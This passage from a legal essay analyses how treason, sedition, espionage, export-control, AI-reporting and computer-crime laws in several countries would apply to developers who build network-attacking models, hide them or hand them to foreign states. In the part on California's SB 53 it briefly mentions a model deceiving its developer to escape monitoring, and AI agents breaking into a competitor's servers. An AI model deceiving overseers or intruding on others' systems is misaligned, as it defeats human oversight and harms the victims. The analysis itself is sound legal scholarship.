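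The purpose must go beyond a private quarrel. The older cases collected by the U.S. Supreme Court include one from 1808 in which smugglers attacked troops enforcing a trade embargo. The court that heard the case treated the attack as a riot. In 1863, by contrast, a court held that fitting out and sailing a private warship for the Confederacy was levying war.

These cases are hard to apply to a cyberattack. *Treason and Cyberwarfare*, an article on the legal blog Take Care, considers levying war a more natural fit for such attacks than aiding an enemy, partly because the prosecution needn't prove a foreign connection. But suppose three people in different cities set ten thousand copies of a model to work on shutting down the army's networks. The operation may do more damage than Burr's boats could have done, yet no body of men has assembled. A modern judge could decide that acting together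 online counts as assembling. But Marshall advised courts not to extend treason "by construction to doubtful cases" and to leave new dangers to the legislature.

### The related crimes

Congress has in fact passed several laws for conduct that falls short of treason.

| Offence | What the offender does | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Misprision of treason (section 2382) | knows of a treason, conceals it and does not promptly report it | 7 years |
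| Rebellion or insurrection (section 2383) | incites, starts, assists or joins an insurrection against the United States, or gives it aid or comfort | 10 years |
| Seditious conspiracy (section 2384) | agrees with someone else to levy war, or to use force against the government in one of several listed ways | 20 years |

Misprision of treason, like treason itself, applies only to people who owe allegiance to the United States. If they know of a treason, they must report it to the president, a federal judge, or a governor or judge of a state. An employee who tells only the company's board has not met this duty. Insurrection and seditious conspiracy have no allegiance requirement, so they cover foreigners too. A conviction for insurrection bars the offender from federal office.

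For a group of developers, seditious conspiracy is the most dangerous of these charges because the agreement itself is the crime, even if they haven't begun to carry it out. Under the U.S. Code, two or more people commit it if they conspire to use force to overthrow the government, oppose its authority, hinder or delay "the execution of any law," or seize federal property. Prosecutors can also prove the charge without two witnesses to the same act.

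The latter advantage is controversial. In Cramer's case the Supreme Court said that Congress could not avoid the two-witness rule merely by renaming treason. Lower courts have mostly avoided the problem by finding that each newer crime lacks some element of treason. Pearlstein thinks that comparing elements may be too formal where a prosecution threatens freedom of expression. Her concern would apply to a case that rested mainly on what a developer's staff had written about politics.

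The most important modern prosecutions followed the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump tried to stop Congress from certifying his election defeat. Juries convicted ten members of two far-right groups, the Oath Keepers and the Proud Boys, of seditious conspiracy, and four others pleaded guilty. Stewart Rhodes, who led the Oath Keepers, received 18 years although he never entered the building, and Enrique Tarrio of the Proud Boys received 22 years although he was not in Washington that day.

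On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump pardoned Tarrio and cut Rhodes's sentence to the time he had already served. He also granted clemency to nearly everyone else charged over the attack. Commuting a sentence to time served ends the punishment but doesn't by itself cancel the conviction. The cases still show how a jury can infer an agreement from messages, stores of weapons and coordinated movement. They also show that a conspirator's legal exposure in practice depends partly on who is president afterwards.

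### Whether a cyberattack is "force"

The Capitol cases involved a crowd that fought the police, so nobody doubted that there was force. It is much less clear whether disabling government networks with an AI model counts as "force", and American courts have not settled the question.

Seditious conspiracy requires force against the government's own authority or property, a limit that is old and fairly firm. In *Baldwin v. Franks* (1887), a mob had driven Chinese residents out of a California town, in violation of their treaty rights. The Supreme Court held that this was not seditious conspiracy, because the mob had used force against private people rather than against the government. An attack on a bank or a rival developer, however destructive, is therefore outside the statute.

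On the narrow reading, force means physical violence, or at least people who are ready to use it. Congress wrote the original law in 1861 with armed rebels in mind. It has since passed separate laws against breaking into computers and damaging them, which it probably wouldn't have needed for government systems if "force" already covered such attacks. When a criminal statute is truly ambiguous, courts are supposed to choose the reading that favours the defendant. The narrow reading also avoids a result few people would want, in which protesters who "hinder" the execution of a law by overloading a tax agency's website for an afternoon face 20 years in prison as seditionists.

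On the broad reading, an act counts as force because of its effect. The Stuxnet malware damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges, as a bomb could have done. The Supreme Court took a similar view of indirect harm in *United States v. Castleman* (2014), a domestic violence case, reasoning that someone who slips poison into a drink uses physical force even though the poison does the injury. A person who sends a command that makes a generator tear itself apart looks much like the poisoner. Section 2384 also does not mention weapons, crowds or violence, and a government whose air defences have failed is no better off if the attack was remote.

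The broad reading is more persuasive for attacks that break equipment or endanger people, and the narrow one for attacks that don't. If a group uses its model to copy an agency's files, it has used stealth rather than force. If it makes the turbines at a military base destroy themselves, a court would probably call that force. A harder case, between these two, is a group that encrypts every computer at the Treasury so that the government can't pay soldiers or collect taxes for a month. Nothing has broken, and a key would undo the damage, but the government has lost control of its own property and can't carry out its laws. Castleman's case is little help because it concerned bodily injury. A cautious judge would probably acquit on the sedition charge, since prosecutors could still use computer-crime law and Congress could amend the statute.

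The details of the plan may make the question of force easier to answer. If the group intends to cut the power so that armed supporters can occupy a building, the agreement includes ordinary force, and the model is just another tool. The same is true if the group accepts that patients will die under a plan to shut down hospitals until the government resigns.

Insurrection raises a similar problem for the prosecution. Section 2383 doesn't contain the word "force", but people normally understand an insurrection as a violent rising by a group, so a court would probably read something like force into the word "insurrection".

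### The argument that no court would convict

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that individual chief executives might plausibly gain the power to carry out a coup against the US government. One argument is that a company building towards such power is not yet breaking the law, and that no court would convict today's developers of treason or sedition. This argument relies on free speech, on how rarely anyone's conduct meets the legal definition of treason, and on the difficulty of proving a conspiracy.

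The free-speech argument concerns developers' public statements that they want to build machines powerful enough to transform or displace governments. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the First Amendment protects even calls for violence unless the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a protester who shouted about taking the street later. Nobody knows when a model capable of a coup will exist, so talk of building one is hardly a call for imminent action.

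The protection for advocacy covers what developers say, but not a command that sets a model to attack an army network. Protected statements can also be used as evidence, as Haupt's remarks about Germany were. An executive commits no crime by publishing an essay on why AI should replace elected politicians, but if he later attacks the government's networks, a prosecutor may read the essay to the jury.

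The rarity of treason convictions doesn't show that a particular defendant's conduct falls outside the definition of treason. The rarity premise is that the United States has convicted fewer than a dozen people of treason in its history, and that judges would follow this tradition of restraint. That number looks too low, since Crane counts nearly a dozen treason prosecutions after the Cramer decision alone, with convictions in nearly all of them. Crane thinks treason charges disappeared after 1954 mainly because Congress had given prosecutors other charges that are easier to prove. His explanation is convincing, but it offers a developer little comfort, because a person who escapes a treason charge for this reason would be tried on another charge instead.

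The last premise comes from *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in which the Supreme Court warned prosecutors not to prove conspiracies by "piling inference upon inference". A prosecutor would have to guess what a future model could do, then guess that its makers had agreed to use it against the government. Such a case would indeed fail against a company that is only training models.

But the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Direct Sales*. The company sold morphine by mail, in huge quantities and at a discount, to a doctor who was supplying it illegally. The Court held that a seller of a dangerous, restricted product can join a customer's conspiracy if it knows of the illegal purpose and works to promote it. This precedent would seriously weaken the defence of a developer that kept raising the usage limits of a customer it knew to be planning a coup.

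The argument's conclusion about companies that openly develop AI today is therefore right, but its reasons are weaker than they could have been. These companies are safe from such charges because they have no enemy to help, no plan to use force and no intent to betray. If those facts changed, free speech and the rarity of treason trials would not protect them.

### Building, hiding, refusing and attacking

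Building the network-breaking model is not in itself any of these crimes. If recruiting soldiers falls short of levying war, so does training a model. The open company is plainly safe under these laws, and so are the concealed team and the independent group as long as they only build the model. The team may still be misusing its employer's computers, and the group may hold stolen weights.

If two developers agree to use the model to overthrow the government by force, they commit seditious conspiracy, even if the model never works. A developer who makes the same plan with only a chatbot's help has not conspired with anyone, because a chatbot is not a "person" in current law.

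Hiding the model isn't treason either, although it may breach a reporting duty. It also isn't misprision of treason, because that crime requires a treason to conceal. A member of the concealed team would risk a misprision charge only if, for example, he learned that a colleague was running the model for an enemy army and helped to cover it up.

Secrecy can still hurt the team in a later trial. In Cramer's case, the Supreme Court gave some weight to the fact that the men had met openly. A team that has faked its computing records and used code names gives a prosecutor more evidence to use against it. The team can reply that people also hide projects because they fear their employer will cancel them or because they hope to sell the result. That reply would be a good answer to a charge of treason, but it would not help against a charge of theft.

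Politicians are most likely to allege treason when a developer refuses to hand over its model. In Cramer v. United States, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that people may help an enemy by criticising the government, profiteering or "striking in defense plants", but that none of this is treason without an intent to betray. A developer that withholds a model from the army in wartime resembles the strikers. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms while American forces were preparing for or fighting a war, and it lost contracts.

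How a developer refuses matters more than its reasons. It may go to court, let its contract lapse or accept the penalty for disobeying an order. If its executives agree to have armed guards keep federal marshals out of a data centre, they are conspiring to hinder the execution of a law by force. Deleting the weights before the marshals arrive could be contempt of court or obstruction of justice, but it is not force against anyone. The independent group faces the same choice when agents arrive with a warrant.

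A developer might also disable a copy it has already delivered. An engineer who triggers a hidden off-switch in a military model during a battle has probably committed a computer crime. He has committed treason only if he did it to help the enemy. If he did it because he thought the operation was a massacre, his motive is some evidence against an intent to betray, but a jury might conclude that he meant to help the other side win.

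Once the holders of the model use it against the state, all of these charges become possible, and the differences between the three holders begin to matter. The open company's executives would need many employees to carry out an attack, which would leave witnesses and a long trail of messages. Employees who knowingly helped would join the conspiracy, but those who merely kept the servers running without knowing of the plan would not. The concealed team is smaller and already used to secrecy, so its agreement is harder to discover but easier to infer once investigators find the team.

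A member of the independent group could act alone, perhaps disabling half the government with thousands of copies of the model. Section 2384 would not cover him because it requires a fellow conspirator, and treason by levying war requires an assembled body of men. Section 2383 could apply, because one person can "set on foot" an insurrection, but a court might doubt that one man's use of software amounts to an insurrection. When these laws took shape, nobody could attack a government on that scale without recruiting other people. Prosecutors would have to rely on computer-crime law and, if anyone died, on murder law. Congress could close the gap by making it a crime for any person to disable essential government functions in order to overthrow the government.

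Working for an official does not remove the legal risk. Suppose the concealed team gives its model to a president who has lost an election and wants to lock Congress out of its own systems while loyal troops surround the building. The team could say it was obeying the head of the executive branch. Rhodes made a similar argument at his trial, claiming that the Oath Keepers were waiting for Trump to call on them under the Insurrection Act, a law on the domestic use of troops, but the jury convicted him. Section 2384 protects the authority of the United States, which includes Congress and the laws on the transfer of power, so the team's best hope would be a pardon from the president.

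### Britain and Germany

The American definition borrows its main phrases from England's Treason Act of 1351, which is still in force. That act covers levying war against the monarch and aiding the monarch's enemies but, unlike the American definition, also makes it treason to "compass or imagine" the monarch's death. A plot can therefore be treason before anyone assembles, if the plotters do something to advance it. The maximum penalty has been life imprisonment since 1998. Britain last executed someone for treason in 1946, when it hanged William Joyce, who had broadcast for Nazi Germany. He was not a British subject, but the courts held that he owed allegiance because he held a British passport.

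A developer who planned a coup in Britain might also face prosecution under the Treason Felony Act 1848. The Act covers plans to levy war in order to put "force or constraint" on Parliament, and it too carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. "Constraint" describes a locked computer network better than "force" does, but the plan must still be to levy war, so the same difficulty arises.

Under section 81 of the German Criminal Code, a person commits high treason by undertaking, with force or the threat of force, to destroy the Federal Republic or change its constitutional order. The offence does not depend on allegiance, so a foreigner can commit it. The penalty is life imprisonment or at least ten years. Preparing a specific plan of this kind is a separate offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Members of a group around Heinrich XIII Prinz Reuss went on trial in 2024, accused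 of preparing an armed coup.

German judges would also have to decide whether a cyberattack is force. In 1995 the Federal Constitutional Court read the word fairly strictly, holding that protesters who merely sat in a road had not used "force" under the law on coercion. Destroying machinery would more easily count as force than locking a ministry out of its files. Because a threat is enough, a group that credibly threatened to wreck the power grid unless the government resigned could commit high treason without carrying out the attack.

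German courts may also reduce the sentence, or impose none, if a plotter voluntarily abandons the plan and averts or greatly reduces the danger that others will carry it out. A group that gave up its coup and surrendered its model in time could ask for this leniency. In the United States, the agreement alone completes a seditious conspiracy, so members who change their minds the next day have already committed the crime and depend on prosecutors agreeing to a deal.

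## Giving the system to a foreign state

A developer who gives a powerful model to another government in peacetime has not committed treason under American law, because that government is not an "enemy". Prosecutors would turn to the laws on espionage, trade secrets, foreign agents and exports, which each require different proof and can apply even when the recipient is an ally.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum for one count |
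|---|---|---|
| Gathering or leaking defence information (18 U.S.C. 793) | the accused obtained national defence information, or passed it to someone not entitled to it, with reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign nation | 10 years |
| Delivering defence information to a foreign government (section 794) | the accused delivered such information, or tried to, with the same intent or reason to believe | life, or death in some cases |
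| Economic espionage (section 1831) | the accused took or received a trade secret without authorisation, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government or its agents | 15 years and $5 million |
| Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | the accused took or received a trade secret without authorisation for someone else's economic benefit, knowing this would injure the owner | 10 years |
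| Acting as an unregistered foreign agent (section 951) | the accused agreed to act in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control and did so without notifying the Attorney General | 10 years |
| Breaking export controls (50 U.S.C. 4819) | the accused wilfully exported an item without a licence that the rules required | 20 years and $1 million |

### Defence secrets and foreign direction

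The espionage sections protect information "relating to the national defense", which the Supreme Court read broadly in *Gorin v. United States* (1941). The Court also held that prosecutors need not show intent to harm the United States if the accused meant to help a foreign nation, friendly or not. Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy intelligence analyst who gave secrets to Israel, received a life sentence in 1987.

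A developer's best defence would be that the government never treated her weights as secret. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), a federal appeals court reversed the espionage conviction of a man who had collected information on the American aircraft industry for Germany, mostly from publications and conversations. The court reversed it because the armed forces had not tried to keep the information secret. It let stand his conviction for failing to register as a foreign agent.

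Since *Heine*, courts have usually asked whether the government guarded the information. Frontier weights are harder to obtain than the trade magazines in that case, but it is the company that guards them, so an ordinary commercial model would probably fall outside the espionage sections. Those sections would cover a version trained on classified data, or a list of the weaknesses that Mythos found in classified systems. It is uncertain whether they would cover a model that the NSA has designated a "covered frontier model" using its classified benchmark. The test results may be secret, but the designation does not make the weights a government secret.

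Section 951 can apply even if no secret is involved. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia after he passed on private information about users' accounts. The section exempts most people engaged in a "legal commercial transaction", so a developer who openly sells a foreign ministry access to her model is not the ministry's agent. She could become one if she agreed to recruit colleagues for the ministry or report on a competitor's research.

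Investigators may not know at first whether a foreign government is involved. In autumn 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee, a Saudi national, and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Asianet Newsable reports that Jay Clayton, the chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, cited the arrest when he warned of commercial and state espionage, but did not call the case state-sponsored. Without evidence that a foreign government was involved, prosecutors could not charge economic espionage or a violation of section 951.

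### Linwei Ding and the difference between theft and a gift

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who worked on software for the company's AI supercomputers, shows how hard that link can be to prove. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to a personal account, more than 1,000 according to the later indictment. The files described Google's chips and the systems that join thousands of them to train large models. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company, Rongshu, and founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors also accused him of having an intern use his ID card to make it seem he was in the office while he was in China.

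In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a government-backed talent programme in China, but only later in 2023. Benefiting a Chinese company is not the same as benefiting the Chinese state, and the intent has to exist when the accused takes or copies the secret.

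According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to 12 months less a day in prison and two years of supervised release. The judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too lenient for a "brazen" theft. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. The maximum penalties in the table are therefore a poor guide to what a first offender will serve.

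Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the sanctions cover five Chinese entities. The department could impose them without persuading a jury that the Chinese government had benefited.

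The trade secret laws punish taking without authorisation, so an owner can't break them by giving away her own secret. If Google had sent the same files to Zhisuan, there would have been no theft. But a chief executive who holds a third of the shares and sends the weights abroad without the board's approval is giving away the company's property, much as Ding did. The concealed project's team is in the same position, and if it deals directly with a foreign intelligence service, prosecutors will have the evidence of state benefit that they lacked against Ding. The independent group can be prosecuted if it knows that its copy is stolen, because both trade secret offences also cover receiving or possessing a stolen secret.

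### Whether model weights are export-controlled

Export law applies whether the person sending a system abroad owns it or stole it. On 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, added the weights of advanced AI models to its control list. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the entry covered models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A company needed a licence to export the weights to any country, and the bureau would presume against granting one for countries outside a group of allies. The entry excluded published weights and closed models less powerful than the best published one. The bureau believed that no existing model met the definition.

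The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it, but it did not remove the text. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* pointed out in July 2026 that the control on weights was still in the regulations, so officials could have revived it without notice. A new rule on advanced chips formally rescinded the old one on 19 November 2026, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the new rule removed the entry for weights. As of early December 2026, no entry on the Commerce Department's list covers model weights as such.

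Weights that no entry describes can still need a licence, because unpublished American technology is generally subject to the export regulations. The owner can send them to most countries without a licence, but needs one for embargoed countries, organisations on the department's blacklist, and military intelligence agencies in China, Russia and some other states. The weights may also fall under an entry written for something else. Since 2022 the department has controlled technology for developing "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences. That entry probably doesn't cover a general-purpose model, but it might cover a version built specially to break into networks.

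Technology can be exported without leaving the country. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer in San Francisco who gives a visiting Iranian researcher a copy of unpublished weights has therefore exported them to Iran. The rule doesn't cover permanent residents of the United States. Ding became a permanent resident in 2021, so Google did not need an export licence to let him see its files.

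The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter, as it did to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. The letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, required a licence before Anthropic exported Mythos or Fable "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the order covered the company's own foreign employees, and that officials had given only verbal evidence of the weakness in Fable's safeguards that apparently worried them.

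According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the letter's legal bases were a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and the rule on military intelligence users. That rule names particular countries, but the letter applied to all countries. The Commerce Department had advised companies three times since 2009 that letting customers use software remotely is not an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the letter's breadth unprecedented but notes that such letters are routine for chip sales to China.

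Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreigner's prompt "releases" a model, since the user never sees the weights. The government could reply that a competitor can train a copy of the model on its answers to enormous numbers of questions. But the comparison with finished programs favours Anthropic, because the deemed export rule doesn't cover them even though a determined engineer can reconstruct their source code. No court had settled the question when the department lifted the controls on 30 June, although a customer with employees in Canada had sued.

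This argument would not help an owner who sends a foreign government a copy of the weights, because she would be transferring the technology itself. The department could therefore stop her by letter with much stronger legal support than it had against Anthropic. It can also act quickly. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of the export bureau told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the June letter and had not needed to.

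### One owner and three recipients

Suppose the sole shareholder of the open company wants to give its unpublished weights to a foreign government. The weights contain nothing classified, and the Commerce Department has not sent her a letter.

If the recipient is an ally such as Britain, the developer probably needs no licence to transfer a general-purpose model. A version built to break into networks might be a controlled item, but an exception allows most such transfers to allied governments. A version designed for the military could come under separate arms-export rules, which often require a licence even for allies. The gift alone does not make her a British agent, but she would have to notify the Attorney General before carrying out tasks for British intelligence in the United States.

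If the recipient is a rival such as China, the developer's legal exposure depends largely on which office receives the weights. Sending them to military intelligence without a licence would be a serious crime if the developer knew who the recipient was. On a plain reading of the current rules, sending a general-purpose model to a civilian science ministry that is not on the blacklist might need no licence, which is surprising given how tightly the same rules restrict the chips that train such models. The version built to break into networks would need a licence, because the exception for intrusion technology excludes the Chinese government. Officials would probably send a letter to anyone planning such a gift as soon as they heard of it.

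A gift to the government of Iran is illegal in almost any form unless the Treasury licenses it. Sanctions law covers services as well as technology, so helping Iranian engineers install the model would be a second violation. The developer might claim the law's exception for "informational materials", which protects the exchange of books, films and similar works. Nobody knows whether the exception covers model weights, and it is unlikely to protect work she does specially for the recipient. If she made the gift during the fighting with Iran and meant to help the other side, prosecutors could also consider a treason charge.

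The result changes if she publishes the weights for anyone to download, because the Commerce Department's rules generally do not apply to published technology. The withdrawn control on weights had a similar exception. She might therefore be free to give the model to every government at once while needing a licence to give it to just one. The exception protects scientific exchange and free speech, and publication gives no single rival an exclusive advantage. But the exception makes little sense for the network-breaking model, because a hostile service would gain as much from a public download as from a private gift.

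### China's claim on private technology

The Chinese state can demand companies' help and can also restrict what they send abroad. The Export Control Law of 2020 covers technology and services as well as goods. It also applies when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides a controlled item to a foreigner, much like the American deemed export rule. A separate catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export without permission. In 2020 the authorities added personalised recommendation technology to it, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok.

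The state secrets law is broader than its American counterpart because it covers science, technology and economic development, and can apply to information the state did not produce. If officials classify a private company's model, an employee who gives it to a foreign organisation can be imprisoned for life, and the criminal code allows the death penalty if the harm is exceptionally grave.

Beijing used its power over foreign investment in the case of Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and coding. Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. After Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment in 2025, Butterfly Effect closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and re-incorporated in Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026)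 says the move let the company get around American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI companies. Meta bought the company that December for more than $2 billion.

Chinese regulators began reviewing the sale in January 2026. In March they barred two of the founders from leaving the country. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited foreign investment in Manus and ordered the parties to cancel the sale. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* cites a source who saw the order mainly as a warning, since a completed deal is hard to undo.

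That prediction proved wrong. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August Manus announced it was returning to independence. It would also delete some users' data from the period after the sale, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta says the purchase complied with the law, and the company it bought was formally Singaporean. But Meta had already built Manus's technology into some of its products, and its engineers can't forget what they learned from it, so Beijing could not recover all of the knowledge along with the company.

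### Obligations to two states

Manus left China partly to satisfy American investment rules, and China then undid its sale to an American buyer. Other developers can face conflicting demands from two states without moving. The American rule of January 2025 applied to weights trained anywhere on chips subject to American controls. Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese company that would have needed an American licence to pass its own model to another company in China. The November 2026 rule ended that conflict.

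China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue anyone who helps carry out a foreign government's discriminatory measures against them. If an American developer with a subsidiary in Shanghai cuts off a Chinese customer because the Commerce Department requires it, the subsidiary may have to defend that decision in a Chinese court. A US government licence to keep supplying the customer would solve the problem, but the developer can't force the government to grant one.

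An individual employee can be in a worse position. A Chinese citizen working in California on the open company's weights has a duty under China's National Intelligence Law to assist intelligence work, while American law forbids him to copy the weights for a foreign service. An American court would not accept the Chinese duty as a defence. It might accept duress, but that normally requires an immediate threat of death or serious injury, so threats to his relatives' jobs or passports would not be enough. His safest course under American law is to hire a lawyer and report any request for the weights before he hands anything over, though this could put his family in China at greater risk.

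If two states only forbid certain transfers, a developer can obey both by keeping the weights where they are until she has permission from each. She cannot obey both if one orders a transfer that the other prohibits. She then has to choose which law to break, and her choice may depend less on her nationality than on where she and her staff are. Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore, but two of its founders were still within reach of the Chinese authorities.

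## Running a system without permission

A developer that keeps its weights at home can still break the law by how it runs them. It may lack a required licence, or have skipped a required report or safeguard. Its system may also act on other people's computers without authorisation, which caused most of the legal trouble in 2026.

### Licences

The United States, the European Union, Britain and China all let a company train a frontier model without a licence. So the open company needs no permit to build its network-breaking model in any of them, and hiding a model does not make the concealed team an unlicensed operator.

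China comes closest to licensing, but its system covers public services rather than training. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator. Although this is formally only a filing, in practice officials test the model's answers and can hold up a service that fails. They can also suspend a service that ignores an order to comply. The measures apply only to models offered to the public in mainland China, so a model kept in a laboratory or given only to a ministry needs no filing under them, even if it is dangerous.

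The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create something like a licence for release. It covers anyone who produces, owns or substantially modifies a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, if the model is for use in interstate or foreign commerce. These developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, give the department their code, training data and weights. A developer that refused, or that released a model without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

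But the bill gives the department no power to reject a model. A developer that took part and handed over what officials asked for could release a model that had done badly in every test. The bill leaves tougher measures to Congress. Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing. The department would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

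The duty to supply weights might matter more than the fine. It would give the government a copy of any large model it asked for, and the bill doesn't restrict what else officials could do with that copy. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*.

That same month Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the export-control letter described in the previous section, although CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the letter did not require a general shutdown. This is the closest an American developer has come to losing a model for lack of a licence. A note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

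According to Lawfare, a site on national security law, Rozenshtein has argued that export controls already work as a "de facto kill switch" for frontier models, and that this raises serious due-process problems. That fairly describes what happened to Anthropic, which has customers and staff from all over the world, but it fits a small secret project much less well. If the independent group's members are all American and nobody else uses the model, they export nothing and need no export licence.

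### Reports and safeguards

Developers have many more duties to report on their models than to ask permission for them. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, though the European Commission could not fine their makers until August 2026.

| | California | New York | European Union |
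|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | much the same companies | makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above about 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| Main duties | publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, tell the state about risks from internal use | publish a safety framework and follow it, register with a state office | document the model, test it, reduce serious risks, protect the weights |
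| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A European fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue would be $1.2 billion for a developer with revenue of $40 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The European Commission can also demand access to a model and, if necessary, restrict it or order its maker to withdraw it from the market. New York requires developers to register, but it does not license models or decide whether they are safe enough to run.

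California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", but it defines them narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a company's agents break into a competitor's servers and nobody gets hurt, SB 53 may not require the company to report anything.

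No general federal statute fills this gap. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers that notifying the government of such incidents was "not optional", but it named no penalty for failing to report them (PJ Media, *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers*, 2026).

These laws suit a company that operates openly and has lawyers, revenue and a reputation, but they are poorly suited to a project that staff hide from their employer. The employer must tell California about risks from models it uses internally, but managers can't report a model they don't know about. SB 53 also excuses false statements about risk if the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The law's fines fall on the company, so the people who hid the model would face dismissal or a lawsuit rather than a statutory penalty.

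The independent group mostly escapes the penalties in California and New York, which apply only to large developers. The revenue threshold protects universities and start-ups from rules they couldn't afford to follow, but it becomes harder to justify once a few people, and not only rich companies, can hold a copy of a frontier model.

### How a handover changes the rules

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. If the open company builds a version of its model only for the French armed forces, that version needs none of the safeguards the act would otherwise require. If the army later lends it to the police for use against ordinary crime, the act applies, and whoever uses it for the new purpose must make sure it complies.

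The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, so a company that sells one system to both a defence ministry and a bank must comply with the act for that system. The exemption also covers only AI "systems", not general-purpose "models", which carry the duties in the table. A developer with a model on the European market therefore keeps those duties even if an army becomes its biggest customer. The most secret projects benefit most, because a model for breaking into networks that its makers deliver only to an intelligence service and never market probably stays outside the act throughout.

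SB 53 has a smaller exception. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer need not assess what the Pentagon might lawfully do with its model. But the developer still has to publish a report when it makes a new frontier model available to an outside user, including an agency, unless the agency is only testing the model.

A handover can therefore reduce public information about a model just as its power increases. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since an army can't be expected to publish a safety report on a cyberweapon. But the European exemption doesn't require any other body to check the system instead, and leaves that decision to each member state.

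### When an agent breaks in

The main American law on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The US Code's *Title 18 § 1030* (2015) sets out the offences most likely to apply to an AI agent.

| Conduct | Required state of mind | Maximum prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a computer without authorisation and obtaining information | intentional access | 1 year, or 5 in serious cases such as hacking for commercial advantage |
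| Sending code that damages a computer | knowing transmission, intentional damage | 10 years if it causes a listed harm, up to life if it kills someone |
| Entering a computer without authorisation and recklessly damaging it | intentional access, reckless damage | 5 years if it causes a listed harm |
| Entering a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss | intentional access | 1 year |

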